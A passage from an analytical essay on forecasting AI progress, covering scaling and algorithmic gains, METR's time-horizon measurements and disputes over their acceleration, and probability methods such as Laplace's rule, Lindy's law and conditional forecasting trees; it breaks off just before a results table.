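Much of the disagreement about the transformer comes from different assumptions about whether its advantage grows with scale. The 2024 study assumed that the transformer reduces error by a constant percentage, which is equivalent to about a 7-fold increase in compute at almost any scale. Gundlach and colleagues let the advantage grow with scale and estimated a 352-fold gain. The earlier data aren't enough to tell which assumption is right. Ho and colleagues also tried equations in which the benefit of scale changed over time, and these predicted held-out results almost as well as their preferred one. They warned, too, that some innovations might be useful only at large scale.

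Gundlach and colleagues' direct experimental evidence comes only from models with up to 29 million parameters. Training the largest of these on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so their extrapolation to 10²² covers about five orders of magnitude. They report that the two main innovations still account for most of the gains if the measured difference in scaling is off by 25% in either direction. LSTMs might also have scaled better if researchers had tuned them for as many years as they have tuned transformers. The exact figure of 352 deserves little confidence, but the finding that the advantage grows with scale is better supported because it already appears within the range of the experiments.

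If it is right, compute and algorithms are not two separate engines. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of modern transformers, each trained with 4.1 times as much compute as the last, would gain efficiency by 63% a year relative to LSTMs. Relative to slightly older transformers, the same series would show no gain. Nobody has to invent anything for the 63% to appear, since it comes from using a known design at larger scale. The table compares what happens to effective compute, measured against LSTMs, if the 63% is independent progress and if it depends on scale:

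| Yearly growth in physical compute | Gains independent of scale | Gains that depend on scale |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1-fold | 6.7-fold | 6.7-fold |
| 2.5-fold | 4.1-fold | 3.4-fold |
| None | 1.6-fold | None |

Both accounts fit a period in which compute grew steadily. They imply different forecasts when that growth slows, and that is when a forecaster most needs to know which is true.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers a less gloomy reading of the same evidence. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected their compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for improvements that don't need more of it. This seems plausible but is untested, since nobody has yet had to do that research.

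Progress that depends on a few large innovations is also harder to extrapolate. Gundlach and colleagues describe long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare changes of design. They add that such a change may look modest in small experiments, so researchers might not recognise it until somebody pays for a large one. The 2024 study looked for a sudden change in the pace of progress and found no strong evidence of one, but reported having too little data to rule out a weaker change.

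### From compute to capability

Training compute has also become a less reliable guide to capability. Transformer reports that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements its rivals had made. A forecaster who knew only the models' training compute would have ranked them wrongly.

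Companies now have more ways to use their compute. Epoch AI found from press reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers. Reasoning models use more compute for each answer. Post-training also uses more, and it doesn't follow the scaling laws that researchers worked out for initial training. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so the amount of useful work that a given stock of chips can do is also changing quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and serving models. Such figures could show developers shifting compute from one use to another, but not how much each use adds to capability.

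A more basic difficulty concerns tasks that AI cannot do yet. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, distinguishes two ways of forecasting. One extends the record of what AI can already do. The other starts from the difficulty of a task, using the human brain as proof that a certain amount of computation and data is enough to perform it. He considers the first more reliable for tasks that AI already performs at some minimal level, and the second much better for tasks it can't perform at all.

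His examples of failed extrapolation are persuasive. In 2013 the economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne assumed that computers could do only what programmers could specify in rules, and deep learning proved them wrong. A 2016 magazine table of what AI could do omitted programming, mathematics and image generation. Erdil makes a similar complaint about Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks exposed to current language models, 20%, by the share of those worth automating, 23%. The result is 4.6% of tasks, but the calculation doesn't allow for growth in the 20%.

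But these are examples of one method's failures. Cotra also reasoned from the brain, and her median now looks too late to most forecasters.

For his own estimate, Erdil assumes the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person has lived for about a billion seconds by the age of 30, so 10²⁴ FLOP should be enough to train a system with human abilities. The largest AI systems passed that level around 2023 without matching people, so he concludes that their algorithms are still worse than the brain's in many areas.

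Erdil then asks how much compute researchers might need to discover better algorithms. Evolution found the brain's algorithm with at most 10⁴⁵ FLOP. AI research has so far used perhaps 10³⁰ at most, which leaves 15 orders of magnitude. If the required compute is equally likely to fall in any of them, and total use grows 1,000-fold by 2030, researchers will cover three of the 15. That gives a 20% chance of finding the right algorithm, which Erdil halves to 10% because the model may be wrong. He thinks the probability is actually significantly higher, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

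This method treats a breakthrough as a fork with a probability, and uses compute to estimate how quickly the search for it proceeds. It still needs a trend forecast for the 1,000-fold growth, and its result is very sensitive to the upper limit. If 10³⁵ FLOP were certain to be enough, the same reasoning would give 60% before the discount. Better data on chips and budgets would improve the 1,000-fold figure, but the limit depends on how hard the missing algorithms are to find.

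## Whether separate breakthroughs add up to one smooth curve

Erdil's calculation concerns one missing breakthrough. Trend forecasters can reply that long trends already include the effects of many breakthroughs. A single technology usually follows an S-curve, but if a successor takes over whenever progress slows, the performance of the best available technology can keep rising along what looks like one line. Dosi and Nelson describe microelectronics this way. Such a trend continues only as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving on time.

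### The airspeed record

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses the airspeed record as an example. He says the record passed through three or four generations of engine, including propellers and turbojets. Engineers improved each generation until it neared its limit, then replaced it with a better one. The last generation, ramjets, reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h. Nobody had a strong enough economic reason to develop a successor, so the record still stands.

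Alexander offers this only as his understanding, and the details are messier. The SR-71, the American spy plane that set the record in 1976, had turbojets that worked partly like ramjets at high speed. The rocket-powered X-15 had already flown about twice as fast in 1967, but its flights didn't count towards the record because a bomber carried it into the air. A forecaster would therefore have needed to know about budgets and record rules as well as engines.

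Successive engines kept the record rising for decades, but not at a constant rate. It rose about eight times as fast after 1956 as before, according to AI Impacts' figures.

### Large advances and small ones

Suppose each generation of a technology improves performance eightfold, or three doublings, and a new generation arrives every six years. Performance then doubles every two years on average. If one generation arrives four years late, performance falls two doublings behind the old trend line and stays at a quarter of the expected level unless a later generation comes early.

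If the advances arrive at random, the reliability of the trend depends on their size. All three technologies below have the same average growth:

| Size of each advance | Average wait | Expected growth in 12 years | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (0.1 doublings) | 10 weeks | 6 doublings | 0.8 doublings |
| Twofold | 2 years | 6 doublings | 2.4 doublings |
| Eightfold | 6 years | 6 doublings | 4.2 doublings |

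If progress comes in eightfold advances, there is a 14% chance that 12 years will pass without one. Yet if the past few advances happened to be evenly spaced, the record could look almost as straight as one made of small steps.

Gundlach and colleagues found that two innovations account for most algorithmic progress, which would put AI's algorithms near the bottom of this table. But compute has grown steadily over the same period, which would smooth the overall trend. Assuming that breakthroughs arrive at random may also be too pessimistic, because researchers have more reason to look for a new method when the old one stops improving. However, they may not have the money to develop it, as the airspeed record illustrates.

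### How METR measures a time horizon

The liveliest dispute about stacked S-curves concerns METR's time horizon. METR gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score. It pays skilled people to attempt the same tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on an expert's estimate instead. It then fits this curve for each AI:

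p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

Here p is the probability that the AI completes a task that takes a person time t, and β describes how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

Suppose that doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. An AI with a two-hour horizon then has even odds on two-hour tasks, a 33% chance on four-hour tasks and a 20% chance on eight-hour tasks. On 30-minute tasks its odds are four to one, or an 80% chance, so its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes.

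A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. The AI usually finishes them several times faster. It can't do half of all two-hour jobs, because most real work depends on background knowledge and has less clear goals than METR's tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon METR then put at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

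Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They thought growth might have accelerated in 2024.

### Multiplying S-curves

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, offer another explanation of the same data. They suggest that developers first improved ordinary language models by adding data and parameters, until the cost became prohibitive. Reasoning then kept the overall trend going. Their model multiplies the two:

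time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow an S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. For models without reasoning, the last term is zero. Ge and colleagues multiply the components because reasoning depends on a strong base model and makes that model much more useful.

They prove a theorem about a simpler version, a product of k S-curves with inflection points spaced α apart:

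f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

For α of at least 2, they establish that f grows in three stages. Up to time 0, it grows in proportion to e^(kx). Between the first and last inflection points, it grows at a falling rate, roughly as exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²). After the last inflection point, it lies between 1/4 and 1, so at most a fourfold gain remains.

The logarithm of σ(x) grows at a rate of 1 − σ(x), which is close to 1 long before the inflection point, exactly 0.5 at it, and close to 0 long afterwards. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add. If three S-curves have inflection points at times 4, 8 and 12, the growth rate of their product f starts at about 3 and falls to about 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 at those times. As a result, f grows about 2,900-fold between times 4 and 8, 56-fold between times 8 and 12, and only twofold between times 12 and 16.

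A fixed set of such S-curves therefore bends downwards on a logarithmic chart, however far apart the breakthroughs are. But this result depends on the peculiar assumption that all three S-curves grow at full speed from the beginning, so the third breakthrough contributes as much to early growth as the first, long before anybody has made it.

The model that Ge and colleagues fit to the data behaves differently because of the "1 +" in its formula. Reasoning hardly affects growth until it takes off, then speeds growth up for a while, and finally stops contributing. To see the difference, suppose that three breakthroughs of this kind have the same inflection points as before and that each eventually raises performance eightfold, by a factor of 1 + 7σ:

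| Time | Growth rate in the theorem | Growth rate with three eightfold boosts |
|---|---|---|
| Long before the first breakthrough | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 0.51 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

If another eightfold boost arrived every four units, the growth rate would stay between 0.47 and 0.57, and the curve would look almost straight on a logarithmic chart. Separate breakthroughs can therefore add up to a smooth exponential. But growth nearly stops within about four units after the last breakthrough, and this is hard to predict from the earlier part of the curve.

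Ge and colleagues interpret METR's extrapolation as a prediction that new breakthroughs will keep coming. They consider this reasonable because breakthroughs have been common over the past decade, but they don't think it is guaranteed. They think people who know the field should judge whether to expect another advance as large as reasoning.

### Fifteen models and three inflection dates

Ge and colleagues fitted their curves to METR's results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. A single S-curve had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, before they wrote. In the two-part model, base ability reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning would reach its own on 6 June 2026. Kwa, West and colleagues had also tried an S-curve, but found an inflection point far in the future.

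Much of this disagreement comes from how the researchers measured errors. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so predicting 4 minutes instead of 8 is as bad as predicting 80 instead of 160. Ge and colleagues fitted the single S-curve to the horizon itself, so those errors are 4 minutes and 80 minutes, and after squaring, the larger one counts 400 times as much. Their curve can be badly wrong about GPT-3.5, whose horizon was about 30 seconds, while barely increasing the total error. The curve depends mostly on the latest few models, whose horizons had been rising by a fairly steady number of minutes each month.

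By this measure the single S-curve had a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But METR hadn't tried to minimise errors in minutes, so the comparison means little. For example, Ge and colleagues also fitted a version of their two-part model in which both parts grow exponentially. METR's exponential is a special case of that version, with γ₂ close to zero, so the version's best fit should be at least as good. Yet the version had a typical error of 54 minutes, because they had fitted it to success and failure on individual tasks. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing errors across these methods isn't fair, and that none of the curves had to predict new data.

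METR objects to fitting an S-curve while growth shows no sign of slowing, because small changes in the data can then produce very different ceilings. Suppose a time horizon growing exponentially has reached 60 minutes. An S-curve with the same early growth and a ceiling of 1,000 hours would also be at almost exactly 60 minutes, while one with a ceiling of 10 hours would be at 55. METR's 95% interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon it estimates at 60 minutes, is 32 to 106 minutes, which is too wide to distinguish the two ceilings.

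### How the forecasts turned out

An S-curve of this type reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which for the single S-curve was 6 June 2025. OpenAI's o3 and Grok 4, leading models released shortly before and after that date, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the curve's ceiling was about three and a half hours.

METR had already published a higher figure. In December 2025, seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' preprint, it estimated almost five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, though the interval started below two. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 and was 12 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that METR's interval for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours, so even the lower bound was above the forecast's ceiling. METR later put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Alexander lists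 the S-curve forecast first among cases where people expected a trend to flatten too soon.

The original trend, a doubling every seven months, would also have given too low a figure. Extended from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes, it gives about four hours for February 2026, a third of METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

The two-part model lasted longer. Its forecast was close to METR's seven-month trend until early July 2026, when that trend would have reached about six and a half hours. After that, reasoning could at most roughly double the horizon, which suggests a ceiling of around 13 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week. If that second-hand figure is right, the two-part model also levelled off too early.

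These failures are evidence against the dates and ceilings that Ge and colleagues estimated. They are weaker evidence against the idea behind the model, since further improvements to reasoning, or an unpublicised new method, could have produced the extra growth. Ge and colleagues had also said that they weren't attempting a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible.

### Did reasoning models open a fork in 2024?

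If reasoning models changed the slope of the trend, the horizon should have grown faster after they appeared. METR (2026) published new estimates in January 2026, using 228 tasks instead of the original 170. The doubling time depends heavily on the first year included:

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
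| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

(METR had not retested the models from before 2023, so the first row for the new tasks combines old and new results.)

The rows overlap because they all include models released since 2024. Later starting dates would produce shorter doubling times whether growth changed suddenly in 2024 or had been accelerating gradually for years.

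The choice of tasks also affects the slope. With the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower estimates for the earlier models and a higher one for the later model make the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and considers them an improvement overall.

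A later correction matters less. METR (2026) reported in March that fixing a statistical mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. At the 89-day pace, the leading models' horizons had doubled roughly eight times between the start of 2024 and late 2025, so the correction would add only a few days to the doubling time.

Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. After April 2024, the best score rose by around 15 points a year, about 90% faster than before. This makes it less likely that METR's particular tasks created the acceleration. But both organisations test many of the same AI models, so a few unusually strong releases would steepen both trends.

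The timing weakens the case that reasoning models caused the acceleration. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the break Epoch AI identified. Reasoning could still be the cause, because a handful of leading models is too few to date a break to the month. But improvements to ordinary models could also have started the acceleration, with reasoning prolonging it.

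### Choosing a break after seeing the data

A test for a break at a date fixed in advance might have a 5% chance of a false alarm. A researcher who tries many dates and reports the one with the strongest result runs a higher risk. With ten independent dates, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real risk is lower, but still well above 5%.

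The econometrician Donald Andrews published a correction for this in 1993. In a standard case, where one coefficient may change at any point in the middle 70% of the record, the test statistic has to reach nearly 9, compared with just under 4 for a date chosen beforehand. A trend in AI with only a dozen or so leading models may not contain enough evidence to pass such a test even if the break is real. (A regime-switching model such as Hamilton's avoids having to choose one date, but still needs enough data to estimate the regimes.)

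New data provide a fairer test, because they had no influence on the choice of date. METR published its three doubling times in January 2026, when its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, was 320 minutes. Extending each trend from there to early September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, gives:

| Doubling time | Forecast for September 2026 |
|---|---|
| 196 days, from models since 2019 | 15 hours |
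| 131 days, from models since 2023 | 24 hours |
| 89 days, from models since 2024 | 48 hours |

Astra's reported time horizon of about 40 hours is closest to the forecast based only on models released since 2024. This favours a lasting acceleration, but not decisively, because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 extended up to 729 minutes, and even the slowest trend would have given 33 hours from that starting point. METR had also changed its tasks again by the time it measured Astra.

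Researchers have since proposed another break, in October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

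METR warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional. Epoch AI, however, counts most of that period, about 18 months, as unusually fast. Both comparisons could be right if progress has accelerated twice, but a smooth curve that kept steepening would look much the same.

It is also unclear what kind of fork this would be. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post about METR's findings, acknowledges that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old pace. Results from unreleased models point instead to a change of slope. Outsiders can't easily check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative.

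### Hours as a measure of difficulty

A jump in the time horizon could also come partly from the scale. METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption. They used the successes and failures of 26 AI systems to estimate how difficult each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI. Then they related difficulty to human time with a flexible curve that could flatten but never fall.

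They found that difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans over most of the range, but hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

To check that this wasn't an accident of curve-fitting, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into 79 families of similar tasks, split the families into five groups, and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their curves were more accurate than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For most individual systems, the difference was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

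Lee gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, so the leading models crossed the flat stretch between those dates. Epoch AI's break and the first reasoning models fall in the same period. A small improvement in ability during that period could have produced a large increase in the horizon.

But the later growth came after the leading models had passed the flat stretch. METR's estimates rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 that November. At that rate, they doubled about every 113 days, much less than the original seven months, though this figure is based on only two uncertain measurements.

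Another result from Nguyen and Fithian suggests that the scale explains even less of the acceleration on METR's published chart. Their model also gives each AI an ability score, and raising this score by a fixed amount multiplies the odds of success on any task by the same factor. The flat stretch doesn't distort these scores. After Nguyen and Fithian rescaled them to fit METR's chart, the scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the corrected horizons did.

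METR's straight-line assumption is wrong between 2 and 30 minutes, but the errors seem to have averaged out over the whole set of tasks. Its chart may therefore track ability more reliably than it tracks hours. If so, a steeper line after 2024 indicates faster improvement, but we can be less confident that an AI had reached a particular number of minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth itself.

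### Beyond 16 hours

The measurements are least reliable for the current leading models. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its tracker that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks from January. Only 31 of those 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left few failures from which to estimate the limit of its abilities. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. Thomas Kwa, one of the main researchers behind the time horizon, wrote in a note for METR (2026) that many people overstate its precision.

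Longer tasks reduce this problem but may create another. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate beyond the current maximum of 30 hours. If there were another stretch where difficulty barely rose, between one day and one week, horizons could again rise sharply with little change in ability.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included longer tasks. Faisal, again relying on The Information, reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes weaker results on tasks that require judgement. METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical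 arguments.

Reinforcement learning, which produced much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, works best when a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, where success may take months to become clear. Progress on checkable tasks could therefore continue along the present S-curve for years, while progress on work that depends on judgement could require another breakthrough.

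Records of real work also give much shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents completed research tasks on their own:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Applying METR's formula to the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The working week reported for Astra is about 18 times the October figure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that the gap between real work and forecasts based on METR's chart is widening. It reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied.

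The 50% horizon grew faster than one might expect from that criticism. By this rough calculation, it doubled about every five months, compared with METR's figure of 3.6 months. But the March figure is shorter than the shortest tasks in the table, and researchers may have given the agents a different mix of tasks at the two dates.

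## Whether the probability of a fork can be estimated and tested

Researchers still disagree about whether AI's trend bent in 2024, even though they have data from before and after. Estimating the chance of a bend that hasn't happened yet is harder. To defend an estimate like the 20% in the running example, a forecaster could count how often similar trends have bent, consider how long this one has lasted, or ask people who know the technology.

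### Counting failures

If an event has never happened, dividing successes by attempts gives a probability of zero, which is far too confident after only a few attempts. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way round this, which statisticians call the rule of succession. Suppose that an event has the same unknown probability p of happening each year, and that at the start every value of p between 0 and 1 seems equally likely. After n years without the event, the weight on each value is proportional to (1 − p)^n, the chance of n failures in a row. The probability of a success next year is the average of p under those weights:

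∫p(1 − p)^n dp / ∫(1 − p)^n dp = [1/((n + 1)(n + 2))] / [1/(n + 1)] = 1/(n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. To look m years ahead, multiply the yearly chances of failure. Most of the terms cancel, and the probability of at least one success is

m/(n + m + 1)

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) applied this rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. He dates serious research from a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College, so by 2020 researchers had failed for 64 years. The rule gives a chance of 16/81, or about 20%, that somebody would succeed by the end of 2036.

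Davidson considers this estimate much too high. In 1956 the same rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten, though ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of time unit. If each month counts as an attempt, rather than each year, the ten-year figure rises to 99%.

His remedy is to replace the initial 50% with a lower "first-trial probability", 1/N. In the version he prefers, the chance of success within the next m trials after n failures is

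m/(N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2. With N = 300, Davidson's central choice, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 16/379, or 4.2%.

In a comment on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of the method, a reader objects that research has no clear-cut "first trial" that anyone could give a sensible probability. But a first-trial probability of 1/N also implies even odds of success within N − 1 trials, which is easier to argue about. Davidson's central choice amounts to a guess that AGI would take about 300 years of research.

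He based the guess on several comparisons, all of which he calls fairly weak. Eleven ambitious goals that scientific fields eventually reached took a median of 75 years, but the list leaves out goals that were never reached. Notable mathematical conjectures have about a 1-in-170 chance of being solved in a given year, but they have little in common with AGI. He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

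### When to start counting, and what to count

Failures count against success only from the date when people started trying, which is itself a matter of judgement. Davidson's results for AGI by 2036 show how much it matters:

| Count failures from | N = 100 | N = 300 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 1650 | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 5000 BC | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |

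Someone could argue for starting in 2000, because computing power comparable to a human brain first became affordable around then, or in 5000 BC, because people have always tried to automate their work. But the last row treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted earlier years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counted for only 139 to 220 modern years. With N = 300, these weightings gave an estimate of about 3%.

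The unit matters more. Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers as a trial, and each 1% increase in the compute used for the largest AI system:

| Unit of trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Research effort and compute were both growing fast, so the years up to 2036 would contain many more of these trials. The central figure for compute also relies partly on a later start date. Davidson combined the methods, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

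The same formula works for a fork in an ordinary trend. If a measure has risen steadily for 50 years without a large jump, Laplace's rule gives a 10/61, or 16%, chance of a jump in the next ten years. If the forecaster instead starts from 0.1% a year, the average rate in AI Impacts' survey of past discontinuities, N is 1,000 and the chance is 10/1,059, or 0.9%. The 50 years without a jump lower this second estimate only slightly, from 1.0% to 0.9%. So when forks are rare, the probability depends mainly on which other technologies the forecaster chooses for comparison.

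### How long the trend has lasted

A forecaster who knows of no comparable technologies could estimate the probability of a fork from the age of the trend. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander recommends this for people who claim to know nothing about what drives AI progress. He appeals to Lindy's law, by which a process will typically continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Suppose a visitor knows only that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago. The visitor shouldn't expect an eruption in the next hour, because it would be a remarkable coincidence to arrive at the end of such a long wait. If the last eruption was ten minutes ago, one in the next hour is quite likely.

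The calculation assumes that the forecaster arrives at a random moment in the trend's life. If the trend is t years old and will last L years in total, t/L is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The trend ends within s years if L is less than t + s, which means that t/L is greater than t/(t + s). The probability of that is

1 − t/(t + s) = s/(t + s)

Most people date the rapid scaling-up of AI from 2019, so the trend was seven years old when Alexander wrote in 2026. Its chance of ending within two years was therefore 2/(7 + 2), or 22%. The chance reaches one half when the additional time equals the trend's current age, so the median forecast is another seven years.

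But AI has other possible starting dates:

| Trend dated from | Age in 2026 | Ends within 2 years | Ends within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, when growth in training compute sped up | 16 | 11% | 38% |
| 2017, Alexander's earliest date | 9 | 18% | 53% |
| 2019, his main date | 7 | 22% | 59% |
| 2024, when time horizons began to grow faster | 2 | 50% | 83% |

Alexander himself counted the change in 2024 as a bend in another essay that year. If the trend's age is measured from that change, it has only a 50% chance of lasting two more years. Even measured from his main date, the trend is more likely than not to change within ten years. Lindy's law therefore supports short extrapolations of AI progress much better than long ones.

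The 22% also doesn't separate speeding up from levelling off, since Alexander writes of a trend "changing shape", which could mean either. This helps his case against people who are sure that AI will level off before it becomes dangerous, because the chance of levelling off within two years must then be below 22%. A forecaster who wants the probability of an acceleration has to divide the 22% on other grounds, and then decide how large the acceleration would be.

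Laplace's rule approaches Lindy's law as its trials get shorter. For a seven-year-old trend, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of a break within two years if the trials are years and 22% if they are months, while Lindy's law gives 2/9, or about 22.2%. Lindy's law therefore shares the defect that Davidson found in Laplace's rule. It gives a trend that began yesterday even odds of ending by tomorrow. Davidson's remedy works here too. If comparable trends last a median of 20 years, the chance that a seven-year-old one ends within two years falls to 2/(20 + 7 + 2), or about 7%.

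The assumption of random arrival is also doubtful. A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, an online summary of Davidson's work, points out that more people become interested in when AGI will arrive as it gets closer. If their number grows exponentially until AGI arrives, half of them will live within one doubling time of its arrival. The same could be true of trends. If interest in a trend doubles every two years until the trend ends, someone picked at random from everyone who ever studies it has about even odds of being within two years of its end.

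The estimate also depends on how the risk of a fork changes as a trend ages. Under Lindy's law, the yearly hazard rate falls as the trend gets older, while a constant hazard rate doesn't depend on age. Epoch AI describes a model that extends Robin Hanson's work on past changes in the economy's growth rate and estimates the wait until the next one. The estimated wait is much longer if the hazard rate falls with time than if it stays constant, and two past transitions are too few to show which assumption is right.

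### Asking people for a tree

None of these calculations uses what people know about how a technology works, and estimates that do use it can be very different. Epoch AI combined five forecasts based on judgement, most of them from 2022, and got a 57% chance of transformative or general AI by 2050, while Davidson's method gave 11%. Epoch AI suspects that the forecasters were relying on recent AI progress, which Davidson deliberately left out.

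To make such judgements easier to examine, a forecaster can break them into steps. In a conditional tree, people name earlier events that would change their minds, then estimate the probability of the final outcome with and without each event. If c is the earlier event and U the outcome, the answers must satisfy

P(U) = P(c) × P(U if c) + P(not c) × P(U if not c)

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Conditional Trees*, a study at the Forecasting Research Institute. Their final question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in population below 5,000. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and related risks and three superforecasters (people with strong records on short-term questions) for about an hour each. The interviewees named plausible warning signs, usually for 2030, 2050 and 2070, and the researchers turned these into 75 precise questions.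 Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The researchers then chose a shorter list for the superforecasters to study more carefully, and 11 experts each answered some of its questions.

A warning sign is informative if it is reasonably likely and would change the final forecast a lot. The researchers measured this as the expected fall in uncertainty, where the uncertainty of a forecast q is

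−q × ln q − (1 − q) × ln(1 − q)

One superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.1%. The forecaster gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would be stopping many people from voting, travelling or using their money, and thought this would raise the risk to 10%. The event therefore accounts for 0.5% × 10% = 0.05%, half of the total risk, so the risk without it must be about 0.05%. Learning whether the event happens would reduce the forecaster's uncertainty about extinction, measured as entropy, from 0.0079 nats to an average of 0.0059, a fall of 25%.

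That was an extreme response. The table gives average results for some of the questions:

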